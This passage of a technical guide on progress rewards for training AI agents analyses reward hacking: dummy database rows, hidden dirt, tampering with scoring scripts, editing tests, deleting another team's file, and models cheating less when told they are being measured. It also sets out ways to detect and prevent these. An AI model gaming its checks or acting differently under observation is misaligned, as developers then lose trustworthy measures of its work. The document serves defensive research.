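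If most groups still fail, the case for a progress reward is strong, provided that failed attempts differ in how far they got and the potential reflects real progress. The work needed to build one varies greatly. Ma and colleagues only had to rerun existing acceptance checks. For TEV, coding agents had to write a generator, a verifier, a progress scorer and reference solutions for each kind of environment, and people reviewed every specification. That much work makes sense for a large training programme on tasks the model almost never finishes, but is hard to justify for a model that already succeeds a few times in every group.

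## How an agent closes the measured distance without doing the task

A progress reward is useful only while a smaller measured distance means that the task is closer to done. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a well-known case from 2016, in which OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and the boat went in circles collecting powerups instead of following the track. Rewarding changes in a potential Φ removes such reward loops, but an agent can still gain by ending its attempt in a state where Φ is high and the task is unfinished.

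### When a reward leaves room for gaming

Skalse and colleagues give an exact test. Call the expected return under the reward used in training J_proxy, and the expected return under the reward that the designer really cares about J_true. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Gaming, in the exact sense, is a change from π to π′. For the boat, π follows the track and π′ circles.

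Under the definition, an agent's behavior counts as gaming only if it lowers the true return. Replacing an honest failed attempt with a fake one does not count, because the true return is zero either way. Faking becomes gaming once it replaces attempts that sometimes succeed.

Skalse and colleagues show how demanding the test is with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms. That gain makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty, so the proxy is unhackable.

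That holds only while the robot follows fixed plans. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has an average proxy return of 0.9 and an average true return of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If an unhackable proxy gives some policies different returns, one policy must be best on both rewards and another worst on both. Each reward can be rescaled so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose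 between these two policies then scores 0.5 on both rewards. If a third policy scores 0.7 on the proxy but 0.3 on the true reward, switching to it from the coin toss raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. To be unhackable, the proxy must therefore give every policy the same rescaled score as the true reward does.

The full theorem also covers agents that choose actions based only on the current state. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of available policies must include some policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also meet this condition.

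For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxies do rank policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, because a proxy that distinguishes two policies of different value can only match the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

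A progress reward with a terminal potential of zero is safe relative to its base reward, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. A designer who keeps the final potential wants to rank failed attempts, so the score can no longer agree with the pass rate for every policy. Strictly, the theorem does not prove this for a language model, which has billions of weights but far more possible histories and so cannot adjust its behaviour after each one separately. But the reversals in the pass-rate calculation show directly that scores that keep the final potential are hackable.

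A proxy that can be hacked is not always hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and they mention experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a more lenient definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states visited by a reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

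This version does not cover an agent whose pass rate rises from 5% to 8% while it learns to fake most of its other attempts, though a designer would surely want to know about that. But it does point to a real danger, which is that a potential can track real progress on every rollout of the untrained model and still be wrong in states the agent reaches only after training.

### Dummy rows in a data migration

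Agents raise a potential without doing the task in roughly four ways. They produce output that passes the checks but has no substance, exploit a distance that measures the wrong thing, make progress by causing damage that the distance doesn't count, or change the measurement itself.

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's 20,000 records from an old database to a new one with a different layout. The designer defines the distance d as the number of rows still missing from the new database, so Φ is the number of rows there divided by 20,000, capped at 1. Doing the job means converting dates and currencies, matching every order to its customer, and repairing records that break the new database's rules. But the agent can produce hollow output instead, using a single command to insert 20,000 dummy rows, which brings d to 0 and Φ to 1.

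If the verifier compares the same row counts, dummy rows earn the full outcome reward. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because the base reward itself is wrong. Inserting dummy rows is an optimal policy even without a progress reward, and training is more likely to find it than a policy that does the migration, because dummy rows work every time and a real migration often fails. With γ = 0.99, inserting dummy rows is also strictly better, since a pass at turn 3 has a discounted value of 0.98 at the start, compared with only 0.55 for a pass at turn 60.

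Now suppose the verifier doesn't rely on the counts but compares the new records with the old ones field by field, and so rejects the dummy rows. With a terminal potential of zero, an agent that inserts dummy rows earns nothing overall. If the designer keeps the final potential at λ = 0.25, the agent earns 0.25 on every attempt. An honest policy that passes with probability p and otherwise ends at Φ = 0 earns 1.25p on average, so inserting dummy rows earns more whenever p is below 20%. Careful work can realistically end at zero, because engineers often run a migration as a single transaction, which the database undoes if any part fails. If honest failures ended at Φ = 0.5 instead, the threshold would drop to 11%.

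The same threshold appears in group-relative training. The table gives the GRPO advantages for groups of eight attempts. In each group, one attempt inserts dummy rows and every honest failure ends at zero.

| Honest successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of the dummy rows | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
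| 2 | 1.71 | −0.18 | −0.65 |

When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, training still reinforces the dummy rows. When two succeed, training discourages them, but less than it discourages an honest attempt that failed. The problem is by far the worst when no attempt in the group succeeds.

Programming agents produce hollow output by writing code that returns the expected answers only for the known test inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this and similar shortcuts. If a model scores the progress, a false claim in the agent's report can raise the score just as a dummy row can.

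### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment similar to the migration with a faulty verifier. A simulated robot works on a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four and a bin on another. It can move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to 24. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

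Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, and the other took it to the bin.

| Hand-written policy | Final sensor reading | Units in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Delivers the dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The sensor barely distinguishes them, and covering is much quicker. Osei then trained an agent on one layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward was the change in the sensor's count plus a potential-based shaping reward for getting closer to the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying some, to the bin. After training, the agent covered two units of dirt, delivered none and ended with a reading of 23. The reading starts at 20, so the agent must also have vacuumed up a third unit and kept it. (Osei's separate tally for this agent shows a rise of 2 and not 3, so one of the published figures is wrong.)

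Osei added shaping because random exploration rarely found any reward, and correctly cites the invariance theorem as proof that shaping cannot create a new gap between the proxy and the true goal. But the gap already existed, and shaping made it easier to find by guiding the agent to the dirt, where it could cover the dirt in one action but needed a whole trip to deliver it.

As a remedy, Osei subtracted 2 for each unit that the agent covered or was still carrying at the end. In this small world, every unit that raises the count ends up delivered, covered or carried, so

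rise in the sensor count = units delivered + units covered or still carried.

The penalty therefore applies to exactly the gap between the proxy and the truth. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, with the same final reading of 23. But its training had also changed, to 800 episodes with half of every batch drawn from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Such a penalty also requires a complete list of the ways to cheat, which nobody has for an agent with a command line.

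### Distance to the wrong thing

A program that measures distance can get either end point wrong. The code that GPT-4o wrote for PRM4RL measured the height of a robot's gripper instead of the height of the object. The agent can also move the reference point. If the designer of the migration defines d as the rows in the old database minus the rows in the new one, and recounts both after every turn, the agent can close the distance by deleting the old records instead of copying them.

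In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues measured what happens when a robot's progress score misjudges where things are. They did no further training. A model, π0.5, proposed N short sequences of movements, and a program simulated and scored each one. The robot carried out the start of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated. Half of the score was for safety and half was for progress, which included moving the gripper towards the right object and grasping it, then lifting the object and moving it towards its goal.

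Khattar and colleagues put errors into the scoring program and rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, they randomly shifted the predicted positions of objects, typically by 10 centimetres in each direction. As N rose from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, but it succeeded every time when they used the accurate simulator to choose its movements.

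This happens because a larger search selects candidates with larger errors in their favour. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the most favourable error along a given direction would be about 12 centimetres among 5 candidates and 24 centimetres among 75. Random errors of this kind should do less harm in training, where they average out over many rollouts, but systematic errors do not average out. Khattar and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues (2026) in which robots optimised against a learned visual score acted on the wrong object more often, because some of those failures scored higher than real successes.

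The frying pan was among the worst of the 60 cases that Khattar and colleagues studied. They picked the cases with the clearest hacking for closer description. On average, an imperfect measure of progress was still better than none. Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of error they tested, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator.

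Selecting less aggressively also helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% at the best setting. When the objects' positions contained errors, the gain was about one percentage point. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that preventing hacking requires limiting either the policies available to the agent or the strength of the optimisation, and these results fit that conclusion.

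### Damage that the distance does not record

An agent can also make real progress in a way that harms something else. In the migration, it could switch off the rule that every order must belong to a customer. More rows would then load, including real ones, but the new database would contain orders with no customer. Rewarding the change in Φ penalises damage only if the damage lowers Φ.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If progress were measured in free megabytes, the deletion would count as a large gain.

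In one of Khattar and colleagues' tasks, the same problem got worse as the search grew. The robot had to move a banana, and the scoring program underestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond. The robot completed the task in every episode, so the completion rate did not reveal that it was also breaking safety constraints. The constraints in these tests cover how the robot grasps objects and whether it touches obstacles or simulated human hands. As N rose from 5 to 50, the number of episodes with a violation rose from four in ten to eight in ten. With only ten episodes per setting, the size of the increase is uncertain.

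The score included safety, at the same weight as progress. Khattar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the robot might still choose an unsafe movement. The first is that the program may predict the violation but select the movement anyway because its progress adds more to the score than the violation takes away. This can happen even with an accurate simulator, and a designer can prevent it by discarding every candidate that looks unsafe. The second is that the program may fail to predict the violation. Khattar and colleagues applied the discard rule to 40 of the cases, with errors in the objects' positions, and counted how often the best remaining candidate was still unsafe. The number rose from 95 decisions at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A progress reward with an added penalty for damage has the same weakness, because optimisation pushes the agent towards the damage that the penalty misses.

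### Changing the measurement

A program that computes Φ reads inputs such as files, sensor values or camera images, and an agent that can alter those inputs can change Φ without making progress on the task. Skalse and colleagues describe a real case of the camera trick mentioned earlier, from work that OpenAI published in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In one of them, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

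An agent with a command line can often edit the script that measures its progress. The migration agent could change the counting script so that it always prints 20,000. *EvilGenie* lets programming agents edit the files that test their work. The tasks in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) let agents tamper with functions that affect the evaluation, skip checks, or infer answers from nearby data.

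A progress reward is more exposed to tampering than an outcome reward. The outcome verifier runs once, after the agent has stopped, and a designer can run it on a separate machine. The program that computes Φ after each turn has to inspect the environment repeatedly while the agent is working in it. If the terminal potential is zero, tampering with Φ does not increase the agent's total reward over the rollout, unless the verifier also reads the files the agent edited.

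In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. Low rates can partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% after the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour.

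### Blocking one exploit leaves the others

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang examined what an agent does after a discovered exploit is blocked. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, a common choice of potential. The test suite was incomplete and had three known weaknesses: a program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, end the testing process early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They measured true success with a complete test suite that played no part in the reward.

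The true pass rate rose to 0.49 over about the first 100 training steps, then fell to 0.12 while the pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of the solutions were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the incomplete suite but less than 10% of the complete one.

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking in 40% of its attempts, and continued training the copies under different rewards. In three copies, they repaired two of the three weaknesses without telling the model. Sixty steps later, these copies exploited the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of attempts, and it accounted for 85% to 91% of all their hacks. The repairs had not reduced the total amount of hacking because the agent had moved to the exploit that still earned a reward.

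Another copy trained on the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, and later to 0.03. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched this copy back to the incomplete suite. It returned to a hack rate of 0.25 in 22 steps, whereas the original model took 164 steps to reach that rate from the start of training. Remembered exploits may not explain all of this difference, since the copy had also become a better programmer. A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained on the complete suite from the beginning and then switched to the incomplete one.

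Even so, the result matters for designers who plan to fade out a progress reward and finish training on the outcome reward alone. This can suppress gaming quickly if the verifier is sound, but the agent may still know how to game the measure and may do so again if later training rewards it. It is therefore safer to find the exploits before the agent learns them.

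## Testing a progress reward before and during training

A designer can find many faults in a progress reward before training by scoring results made for the purpose and checking that the scores make sense. Hu and colleagues automate this for TEV with the eight admission tests mentioned earlier. Generating a task, including running two reference solutions, takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time.

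### Scoring results made for the purpose

A program first produces the output of 14 gaming strategies. They include submitting nothing, submitting the smallest output in a valid format, copying the input files, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, and looking for private files. Each output must score exactly zero with both the verifier and the program that computes Φ.

The potential must also rise to 1 along a reference solution, stay strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, and fall when something destroys finished work. To test each component of the reward, Hu and colleagues take a passing result and damage only what that component should measure. The component must then drop. The verifier, the progress scorer and the two reference solutions may not share any code, so that a bug in one does not spread to the others. The two solutions must produce identical files on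 every version of the task. If the files differ, Hu and colleagues treat the instructions as ambiguous and reject the task.

The remaining tests are simpler. Rewriting a correct output without changing its meaning must not change its grade, and outdated outputs must fail. Different random seeds must give different tasks, and the agent's files must not contain answers or grading code.

The data migration shows what these tests can miss. Its faulty distance was the number of rows still missing from the new database.

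| Test | Result for the row count | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming strategies score zero | Fails, because copying the old records unconverted scores 1 | Strategies that nobody listed, or that start from half-finished work |
| Φ climbs to 1 along a reference solution | Passes | Other valid routes on which Φ stalls or falls |
| Φ falls when work is undone | Passes | Damage to anything that Φ does not measure |
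| Each component drops when its cause is removed | Passes | Other ways to raise the component |
| Scorer and verifier share no code | Passes, even if both count rows | The same wrong idea, programmed twice |
| Two reference solutions agree | Passes | A misreading that both solutions share |

Only the gaming strategies reveal the flaw in the row count, and only because they include copying the input. If the designer then counts only rows with dates in the new format, the copied records score zero, but 20,000 dummy rows with dates in that format still score 1. Of the strategies that Hu and colleagues name, the smallest valid output might reveal this, but only if it contains at least one row, since empty tables score zero.

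Hu and colleagues apply their strategies to the untouched files. An agent may do part of the task properly and fake the rest, so a designer should also run each strategy from partly finished states and check that Φ does not rise. The designer should add any exploit found later in training to the list of strategies.

A reference solution also proves that the task can be finished. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 websites that a language model had generated for training agents, and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The "Add to cart" button did not change the cart, and no button could mark an order as placed, which the verifier required. A progress reward would still reward the agent for finding the right mouse, so training would keep improving attempts that could never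 succeed. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, or 92.9% according to a separately written checker.

### Does high progress predict success?

Results made for the purpose can't show what a real policy will do. The next check is to collect a few hundred rollouts from the model before or early in training and compare each one's final Φ with the verifier's verdict. Zhang and colleagues did this with partly trained web agents, using four measures:

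- *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher Φ than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
- *Rank correlation* measures how closely the order of the rollouts by Φ follows their order by success.
- *Expected calibration error* sorts rollouts into bins by Φ and averages the gap between each bin's mean Φ and its success rate.
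- The *high-progress failure rate* is the share of rollouts ending with Φ above 0.8 that fail.

One study compared three ways of scoring progress: counting visible changes such as clicks and form edits, asking a language model to judge the pages, and checking conditions in the website's database. The database score predicted success best and had a much lower rate of failed attempts with high progress scores. The language model overrated attempts where the page looked right but hidden fields were wrong.

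Zhang and colleagues also report that rollouts with a database score of 0.7 had about a 70% chance of success. This is odd because they built the score from conditions that every success is supposed to meet, so a rollout that meets only some of them should always fail. Presumably some conditions were not necessary, or no longer held at the end.

A progress potential does not have to be calibrated. For the database agent, Φ = 0.75 means that three of four stages are complete, not that the agent has a 75% chance of passing. A low calibration error also does not show that an agent can tell which runs will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent to state its confidence at each step. The agent's mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while its actual success rate was 0.057, so much of the improvement in calibration came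 from learning how rarely it succeeded. An agent that always stated 0.057 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Rank correlation is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on the success rate p. If no two rollouts tie on Φ, then

rank correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)).

A potential that ranks every success above every failure therefore gets 0.87 when half the rollouts succeed, but only 0.38 when 5% do.

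AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it should compare attempts at the same task. Easy tasks tend to have high potentials and many successes, which raises the AUROC across tasks even if Φ cannot rank two attempts at the same task. Group-relative training relies on that ranking. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) calculates AUROC within groups for a model that scores answers. The median was 0.92, but 13.7% of groups had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to guessing. Groups without a success have no AUROC, so for those a designer can use Fu and colleagues' test of resuming partly finished attempts.

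### A good average can hide a bad failure

Suppose a designer collects 200 early rollouts of the migration, using the row count as the potential and a strict verifier. Of these, 170 fail with a low Φ. The other 30 end above 0.8: 12 pass with Φ = 1, 11 run out of turns with most of the real rows loaded, and 7 insert dummy rows and also reach Φ = 1. The high-progress failure rate is

(11 + 7)/30 = 60%.

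Yet the AUROC is 0.98. Each success scores higher than 181 of the 188 failures and ties with the 7 fakes, which gives (181 + 3.5)/188. Φ does not separate the fakes from the successes, but there are too few fakes to lower the average much.

The 60% isn't proof of gaming either, since the 11 unfinished migrations may only need a larger budget. Hu and colleagues' potential would have a high-progress failure rate of 100% on their 192 warehouse attempts, because no attempt passed. The threshold also has to suit the potential. If the potential has four equal stages and the threshold is above 0.75, an agent that always stops at 0.75 never counts as a high-progress failure.

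Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found this kind of masking in a learned reward for robots. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a model called Robometer scored camera images of each attempt. On the untrained policy's attempts, the AUROC was 0.850. Against failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, it was only 0.539. If a type of failure makes up a fraction w of all failures, then

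overall AUROC = w × (AUROC against that type) + (1 − w) × (AUROC against the rest).

Here w was about 0.17, so the easy comparisons dominated. A designer should therefore sort early failures by type and calculate a separate AUROC for each.

Luo and colleagues also derive a way to predict which failures training will encourage. If training maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the share of any type of outcome changes as follows:

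new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for that type) / (average of exp(r/β) for all rollouts),

where β is the strength of the penalty. When training is gentle, a type of failure becomes more common if its mean reward is above that of the rollouts it could replace. It doesn't have to outscore success. For the migration with λ = 0.25 and honest failures that end at zero, this gives the threshold calculated earlier: dummy rows spread while fewer than 20% of honest attempts pass.

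Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one cube and ignore another. They used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while the share did not rise in the other two. The rule was right in all nine of their studies. But it applies only to failures that already occur in the early rollouts, so it will not detect an exploit that the agent has yet to discover.

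### Watching a training run

During training, the designer should plot mean final Φ and verified success as separate curves, because a single reward curve can rise when only one of them does. The success check should also be stricter than the one the reward uses. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, only the complete test suite showed that true success was falling.

Another useful curve is the share of all reward that goes to failed attempts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, trained an agent on command-line tasks with a reward proportional to the number of checks passed and no bonus for finishing. In an audit of 4,352 rollouts, failures had collected 50.09% of the reward, and 48 failures had passed every scenario check that ran but not the verifier's final test. They replaced the reward with

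S + P/(P + D),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for each family of tasks. Every failure now scores below 1 and every success at least 1. Rescoring the same rollouts this way cut the failures' share to 28.72%. That result describes how the reward divides up existing rollouts, not what an agent would learn from it.

Early in training, failed runs normally earn a large share of the reward. With λ = 0.25 and an average final potential of 0.5 for failed runs, they earn 66% of the reward at a 5% pass rate and 9% at a 50% pass rate. A share that stays high while mean Φ rises is more worrying, because the agent is then learning to raise Φ on runs that still fail.

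A rising success rate does not rule out gaming. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policy on Robometer's score, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 10.9. In control runs that rewarded only the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that the extra failures under Robometer did not come from the robot getting better at opening drawers in general. The same happened on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's score, but only to 10.0% after training on completion.

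A control run that uses only the outcome reward is therefore worthwhile, preferably with several random seeds. If the agent never succeeds in the control run, it learns nothing, and comparing the two runs shows little about gaming. The designer can then test both rewards on an easier version of the task.

Finally, someone has to read a sample of the failed runs that scored high on progress. Zhang and colleagues sort failures by asking, in a fixed order, whether the task was possible, whether the environment rejected or corrupted an update, and whether Φ ended above 0.8. They label failures that meet the last condition "reward mismatch" and attribute only the remaining failures to the agent. The order is sensible, but the label is too broad because it also covers an agent that did nearly everything right and forgot the last step.

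Automatic detectors can help choose which rollouts to read. Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six for *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), including one that looks for a falling correlation between the training reward and the true objective. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the cases of gaming, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. A designer who relied on them alone would miss nearly one case in five, and some of them work only if the designer already has a measure of the true objective.

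### Are denser rewards safer?

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested whether dense rewards reduce gaming. Many people expect them to, because rewarding intermediate steps seems to leave less room for shortcuts. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model redefine the function that ran the tests, so that any answer passed. One version of the reward gave credit only for passing every test, and the other gave credit in proportion to the tests passed. They ran each setting ten times.

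Gaming took over slightly later with the dense reward than with the all-or-nothing reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and by the end gaming was about equally common under both. The models found the exploit just as early with the dense reward, but it then spread more slowly, which Wong and colleagues attribute to smaller advantages. Suppose one of 16 answers uses the exploit and the rest fail. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the failed answers earn partial credit for passing half the tests, the exploit's advantage falls to 2.29. That is still by far the highest in the group, so training still reinforces the exploit.

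This result is evidence that making a reward denser does not by itself make it safer. Overwriting the tests earned all the partial credit as well as the full reward, so adding partial credit did not remove the exploit. The experiment covers only one small model and one exploit, and ten runs could miss a modest effect. A potential computed where the agent cannot interfere might also work better than the share of tests passed, since the agent can overwrite the tests.

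Two runs with the dense reward collapsed into extremely long, useless answers, one of them in a version of the task without the flaw. Under the all-or-nothing reward, Wong and colleagues saw this collapse only in runs that also penalised the model for suspected gaming.

Easier problems made a clearer difference. When the model could initially solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, gaming took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and about 70 steps later on average. When more attempts in a group solve the problem legitimately, the exploit's reward exceeds the group average by less.

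### From symptom to repair

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so a designer should confirm the cause before changing the reward. For example, shorter rollouts are a good sign if the success rate on the hardest tasks does not fall.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Loops: the agent repeatedly does and undoes the same work | The reward pays for gains but does not charge for losses, or discounts them differently | Pay the full change in Φ, up and down, with the same γ as the return |
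| Waiting: rollouts grow longer at a high Φ and run out of budget before submitting | The reward pays for the level of Φ at every turn | Pay for changes in Φ, and let the outcome reward count towards earlier turns |
| Plateaus: final Φ gathers just below 1 while the pass rate stays flat | The last stage is impossible or exceeds the budget, or reliable near-misses outscore occasional passes | Check that a reference solution fits the budget; then reduce λ without dividing by the standard deviation, or set the terminal potential to zero once most groups contain a success |
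| Shortened rollouts: the agent takes fewer turns and does worse on hard tasks | γ is below 1, or a penalty per turn makes giving up attractive | Set γ to 1 and remove the penalty |
| Hollow outputs: Φ is high, but the files contain dummy or empty content | Φ measures the form of the output, not its content | Compare the content with a known result, add the exploit to the pre-training tests, and fix the verifier if it accepts the output; if a model scores the steps, consider GRM or ADOPS |
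| One type of failure grows along with success | That failure scores above the attempts it replaces | Remove the credit it earns; Luo and colleagues did so by rescoring images with every object not named in the instruction put back in its place |
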